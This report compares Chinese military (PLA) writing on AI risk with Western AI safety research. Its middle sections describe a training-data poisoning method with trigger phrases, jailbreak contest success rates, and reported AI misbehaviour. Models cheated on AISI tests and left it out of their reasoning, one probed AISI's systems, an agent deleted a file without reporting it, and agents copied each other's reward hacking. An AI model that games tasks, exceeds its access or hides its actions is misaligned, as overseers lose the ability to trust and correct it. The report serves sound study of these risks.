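Nearly all of these writers respond to AI's failures by saying that a human commander must decide. A PLA Daily article of 3 December 2026 repeats this, assigning speed and pattern recognition to algorithms, and value judgements and ultimate responsibility to people. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, measured how often the newspaper has made this promise. Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, then used keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

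| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

Mentions of the promise have therefore grown faster than coverage of AI. If the same share of AI articles had contained it in 2025 as in 2018, the count would have been about 117, 36 fewer than Lim found. But articles linking AI to command, which are the most likely to raise the question of authority, roughly tripled over the same period. Relative to those articles, the promise became only slightly more common. The count supports Lim's point that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message, but it is poor evidence that the PLA has become more worried.

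Lim's method matched phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". It gives a stock slogan the same weight as a careful argument, and would miss the point if a writer made it in unusual words. A writer can also insist that the commander decides without considering that the commander may approve whatever appears on the screen. Lim also acknowledges that an official newspaper cannot show what officers privately believe.

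Lim argues more broadly that Xi is removing the people the promise depends on. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. When Lim wrote in August, two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline officer who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

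This matters for automation bias because an experienced commander has more independent grounds for doubting a machine. But the argument is stronger for strategic decisions than tactical ones. The officer looking at the warehouse is probably a major or a captain, and a purge of generals is weak evidence about how well majors and captains can judge a target.

The purges could also make the data less reliable. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and decision aids that rely on readiness reports or supply records would reproduce the exaggeration. Lim expects much less harm to systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that recognize targets. Among about 340 articles that linked AI to the quality or management of data, Lim found none that traced worse military AI to false reports made under political pressure. Lim leaves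 open whether PLA writers have missed the connection or cannot publish it.

The Central Military Commission knows that units fake results, and its disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Such faking is also a problem for the April 2025 remedy, because a unit that invents exercise scores could also invent its record of overruling bad advice.

### What the PLA asks suppliers for

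Procurement documents show what the PLA wants to buy, so they can be used to check the newspaper's account. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concludes that the PLA sees decision aids as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, leaders could also turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal ones.

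Either motive undermines the human check. Officers whose judgement the PLA doubts would have to decide when the machine is wrong, and an officer who seems disloyal may find it risky to overrule a system the leadership installed. Lim notes that PLA Daily gives almost no support to replacing commanders with machines, so the newspaper's position does not match the purchasing plans.

Probasco and colleagues' chapters on command, targeting and psychological operations describe no PLA requests for explainability or for robustness against adversarial examples. The PLA asked for systems that predict world events, combine data from many sensors, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. A few requests come close to robustness, such as one for better recognition of camouflaged personnel and another for four models to detect deepfakes, along with three datasets for testing them. The PLA wanted one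 command system to have "high reliability", but the phrase referred to its communications.

The lack of any mention of explainability is suggestive, particularly since the Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample worried about trustworthy AI and weak testing. But Probasco and colleagues summarize themes and do not count requests by technique, so they could easily have left out a requirement in a technical annex. Most of the projects were also small, often with deadlines of three to six months, and a buyer may not require an early prototype to explain its outputs. The brief also leaves out most requests related to education and training, which would probably include any purchases for the drills in overruling AI.

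## How do these concerns compare with Western technical AI safety?

PLA authors and Western AI researchers use many of the same words for how AI fails, including "robustness", "poisoning", "explainability" and "control". The agreement is partly real, because many of them read the same papers, and partly a result of translation, because translators have to pick one English word where the Chinese allows two.

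### What translation hides

A single sentence often does not show whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". Bresnick reports that some Chinese authors expect configuration errors in complex AI systems to cause "security risks". A badly configured system might let an enemy in, or it might fire at the wrong moment with no enemy involved. The original word was probably 安全, in which case only the surrounding text could show which meaning was intended. English speakers also muddle the two terms. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

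The other troublesome word is 可解释性. English-speaking researchers often use "interpretability" for working out what the calculations inside a network do, and "explainability" for giving users reasons they can follow. An engineer could understand a network's internals well and still be unable to give a duty officer a useful explanation in two minutes. The writers in Bresnick's sample mostly seem to mean explainability, since they fear that people will not trust recommendations they can't follow. At least one uses the word loosely, blaming fuzzy logic as well as deep learning for poor explainability, even though fuzzy logic usually runs on rules that people can read, such as "if the target is close and moving fast, raise the alarm".

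### Robustness and poisoning

AMS and Western researchers mean the same thing by deceptive inputs. The AMS engineers who designed the car camouflage presented it in 2022 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a US scientific society. They tested it on detectors mostly from American universities and companies.

Western testers now also put a lot of effort into finding text that gets a language model to break its rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security startup Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to break 24 models. A single attempt worked 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even the most resistant model offers little protection against an attacker who can keep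 trying. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

A tank crew with one coat of paint gets far fewer tries than the contest's attackers did. The failures also differ, because camouflage makes a detector miss or misidentify its target, while the contest's inputs make a model do something its developer prohibited. Both are robustness problems, but nobody could use the contest's success rates to estimate how often a painted tank would escape detection.

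Writers in Bresnick's sample warn that an enemy could poison training data until a system becomes unusable, and that the more data a military holds, the harder it is to protect. Bresnick reports no measurements to support either claim.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

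With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. It worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

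The result supports the worry in the Chinese papers about large datasets, since adding clean data did not dilute the poison. But the models tested were text models, smaller than today's leading ones, and Souly and colleagues were considering data from the open web, where anyone can plant 250 documents. A guarded archive of radar images is harder to reach. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

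### Explanations, over-trust and flattery

A commander who can't see why a model gave an answer could ask it, or read the reasoning it writes while it works. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried both methods on models that had broken the rules of cybersecurity tests. When questioned, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

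PLA writers and AISI worry about the same opacity in AI systems, and AISI's results make the worry more serious. But AISI wanted explanations that would help it catch rule-breaking, while a commander mainly wants to know whether the system's advice is sound.

Automation bias means the same thing in both literatures, but the evidence for it is uneven. Sun and Li described commanders who obey only the algorithm, but gave no actual case. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American researchers, tested the idea in a 2024 study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave like these volunteers, a short introductory course could make a PLA commander more likely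 to over-trust a machine.

Chinese and Western accounts of sycophancy also match closely. The June 2026 article that Liu describes attributed it to training methods and human feedback, which is also the standard Western explanation. Teng (2026), in *Beware of AI's "flattery trap"*, summarizes a Stanford study in which Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested three chatbots on mathematics and medical questions, disputed their answers, and counted how often the chatbots changed them. They did so in about 58% of cases. Most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but in about 15% of all cases the chatbot ended up with a wrong answer.

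That study's models are now old, but the problem persists. On a different test, Gray Swan gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, a sycophancy rate of 17.0%. A closer parallel to a commander who has already decided is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, models from both companies sometimes endorsed harmful decisions by simulated users. None of these tests used military questions, which may have no answer key to show that the model was wrong to give way.

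### Loss of control

The two sides differ most on what "control" means. In Bresnick's sample, losing control can mean an accident that escalates, or an enemy who breaks into a system and takes it over. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, also worry about a system that nobody has attacked and that works well, but towards the wrong goal.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing its job. For example, a planning model that earns points for enemy losses in a simulator might learn to leave a sector and re-enter it because the simulator then counts the same tanks twice. This can happen even when nobody has deceived the model or corrupted its data.

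Gray Swan measured how often agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat in this way in 25 scenarios of ordinary work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

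The PLA is more likely to use Chinese models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) places open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst in the same test.

All five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat without being prompted to, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming that a model intends to deceive, and lists military decision-making among the areas where an unintended action could have very serious consequences.

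Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the American evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, though a catalogue can't show how common such cases are.

Some of the PLA Daily articles that Lim collected warn of a problem close to reward hacking, the "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on narrow data does well in evaluation and badly in use. The score is misleading because the test is too easy or too familiar. In reward hacking, the model's own actions produce the misleading score, so a broader dataset would not be enough to fix it.

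Xu and Yang's warning about clashes between AI systems on one battlefield also comes close to a Western concern without matching it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents can also damage each other's work by cooperating. In experiments with 20,111 agents, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A commander who catches one agent cheating may therefore be too late to stop others from copying it.

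### An article that asks whether humans could keep control

One PLA Daily article does discuss loss of control in something like the Western sense. On 21 January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng published a full-page essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", but Rong and Hu spell it out once and then use the English letters "AGI", which suggests the stronger meaning. A translator produced the full English version with AI assistance, so its exact wording deserves some caution.

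Rong and Hu start from the hope that AGI could prevent wars by reducing miscalculation. They accept that it might reduce many errors, but argue that its opacity and unpredictability would create a new "artificial intelligence fog". Better predictions could also make leaders overconfident, and the speed of AGI weapons would give an advantage to whoever struck first. Because countries would be at different technical levels, some would probably field immature systems.

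They then pose a dilemma about deterrence. If a military refuses to let AGI fire weapons, the AGI will deter enemies much less. If it agrees, it puts human lives in the hands of a machine. As a warning they cite an American wargaming study in which language models launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. (They credit it to Cornell University, although the researchers worked at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions.)

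They then ask whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has said he knows of no case in which a lesser intelligence controlled a greater one. They also mention researchers who think humans may be unable to supervise a superintelligent system, but they leave the question open. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that a machine with a command of language would not need killer robots, because it could persuade people to pull the trigger. They conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" to human values.

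This essay is much closer to alignment research than anything else known from the PLA press. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. But both authors work at the National Defense University, so the essay is not AMS writing. They also don't explain how a system might come to have the wrong goals or how to align it. One of their reasons for human control is that people might misuse AI in moments of passion, but this supports controlling the people who use AI more than it supports human control of AI. They close by urging readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

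The essay had no visible follow-up. PLA discussion in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

### Comparing one military with another

Both Chinese and Western authors publish measurements, and both also write essays without them. The AMS camouflage paper reports many measurements. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, for example, Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute instead describe how an enemy could attack an American target-recognition system. The enemy paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, so that the system learns to look for stars, and removes them when war begins. It could then paint stars on civilian vehicles to draw American fire.

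The example is hypothetical, and an enemy causes all four types of failure they discuss. Their main remedy is to keep a human in the loop, as it is in PLA Daily. Civilian academics can also focus on enemy action. Wang, Makanju and Shao's *AI Warfare* (2026) defines its subject as the deliberate manipulation of algorithms, data and AI services. It also cites Souly and colleagues for the claim that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough to compromise a model, although 100 were not enough in that study's main experiment.

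Chinese defence authors also discuss failures that no enemy causes. Both the June 2026 article on sycophancy and the complaints about skewed training data describe such failures. Engineers at the institute that designed the J-20 fighter have warned that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, according to MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*. These engineers work in the defence industry, not for the PLA.

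Bresnick judged Chinese doubts about trustworthy AI to be "largely in line" with the Pentagon's, but did not compare the two systematically. In the podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), Bresnick recalled hearing in Washington that China cares less about AI risk, but said nobody could cite a good source for that claim. The differences Bresnick noticed were more practical. Chinese authors worry that China lacks combat data, because it has not fought a war in 40 years, and that it lacks standards for testing military AI.

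American policy is more specific about testing. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and enough robustness to limit the consequences of failures, whether from enemy action or malfunction. The PLA has published no equivalent, so outsiders can compare American rules only with Chinese commentary.

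American forces also buy AI from companies whose models civilian researchers test in public. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to put advanced AI on classified American military networks. Some public tests also cover Chinese models. Anthropic (2026) included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in simulations designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, so PLA engineers could learn about such models from an American company's research.

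### Priorities or permission?

PLA authors may write so little about misaligned models because they are more concerned about enemies, or because they see the problem but are not allowed to publish on it. Such restrictions seem to affect some subjects, such as the effect of the purges on military data. Lim treats PLA Daily's silence on that subject as evidence of what the institution allows itself to say.

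Rong and Hu's essay is evidence that censorship is not the whole explanation, because the Central Military Commission's own newspaper printed its open doubt that humans could control advanced AI. However, that doubt concerned a future technology, and the supporting examples were foreign. Few militaries would let an author report that a planning assistant in a named brigade had cheated on its task, because this would expose a weakness in a system already in use. Censorship therefore probably explains the lack of incidents and failure rates in the PLA press, while its authors' priorities better explain why they seldom ask how a model could acquire the wrong goal.

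Those priorities are not unique to China. Most Western research on misaligned models comes from AI companies, universities and civilian institutes. The closest Chinese counterpart would be research by China's AI companies and universities, which seldom appears in PLA Daily.
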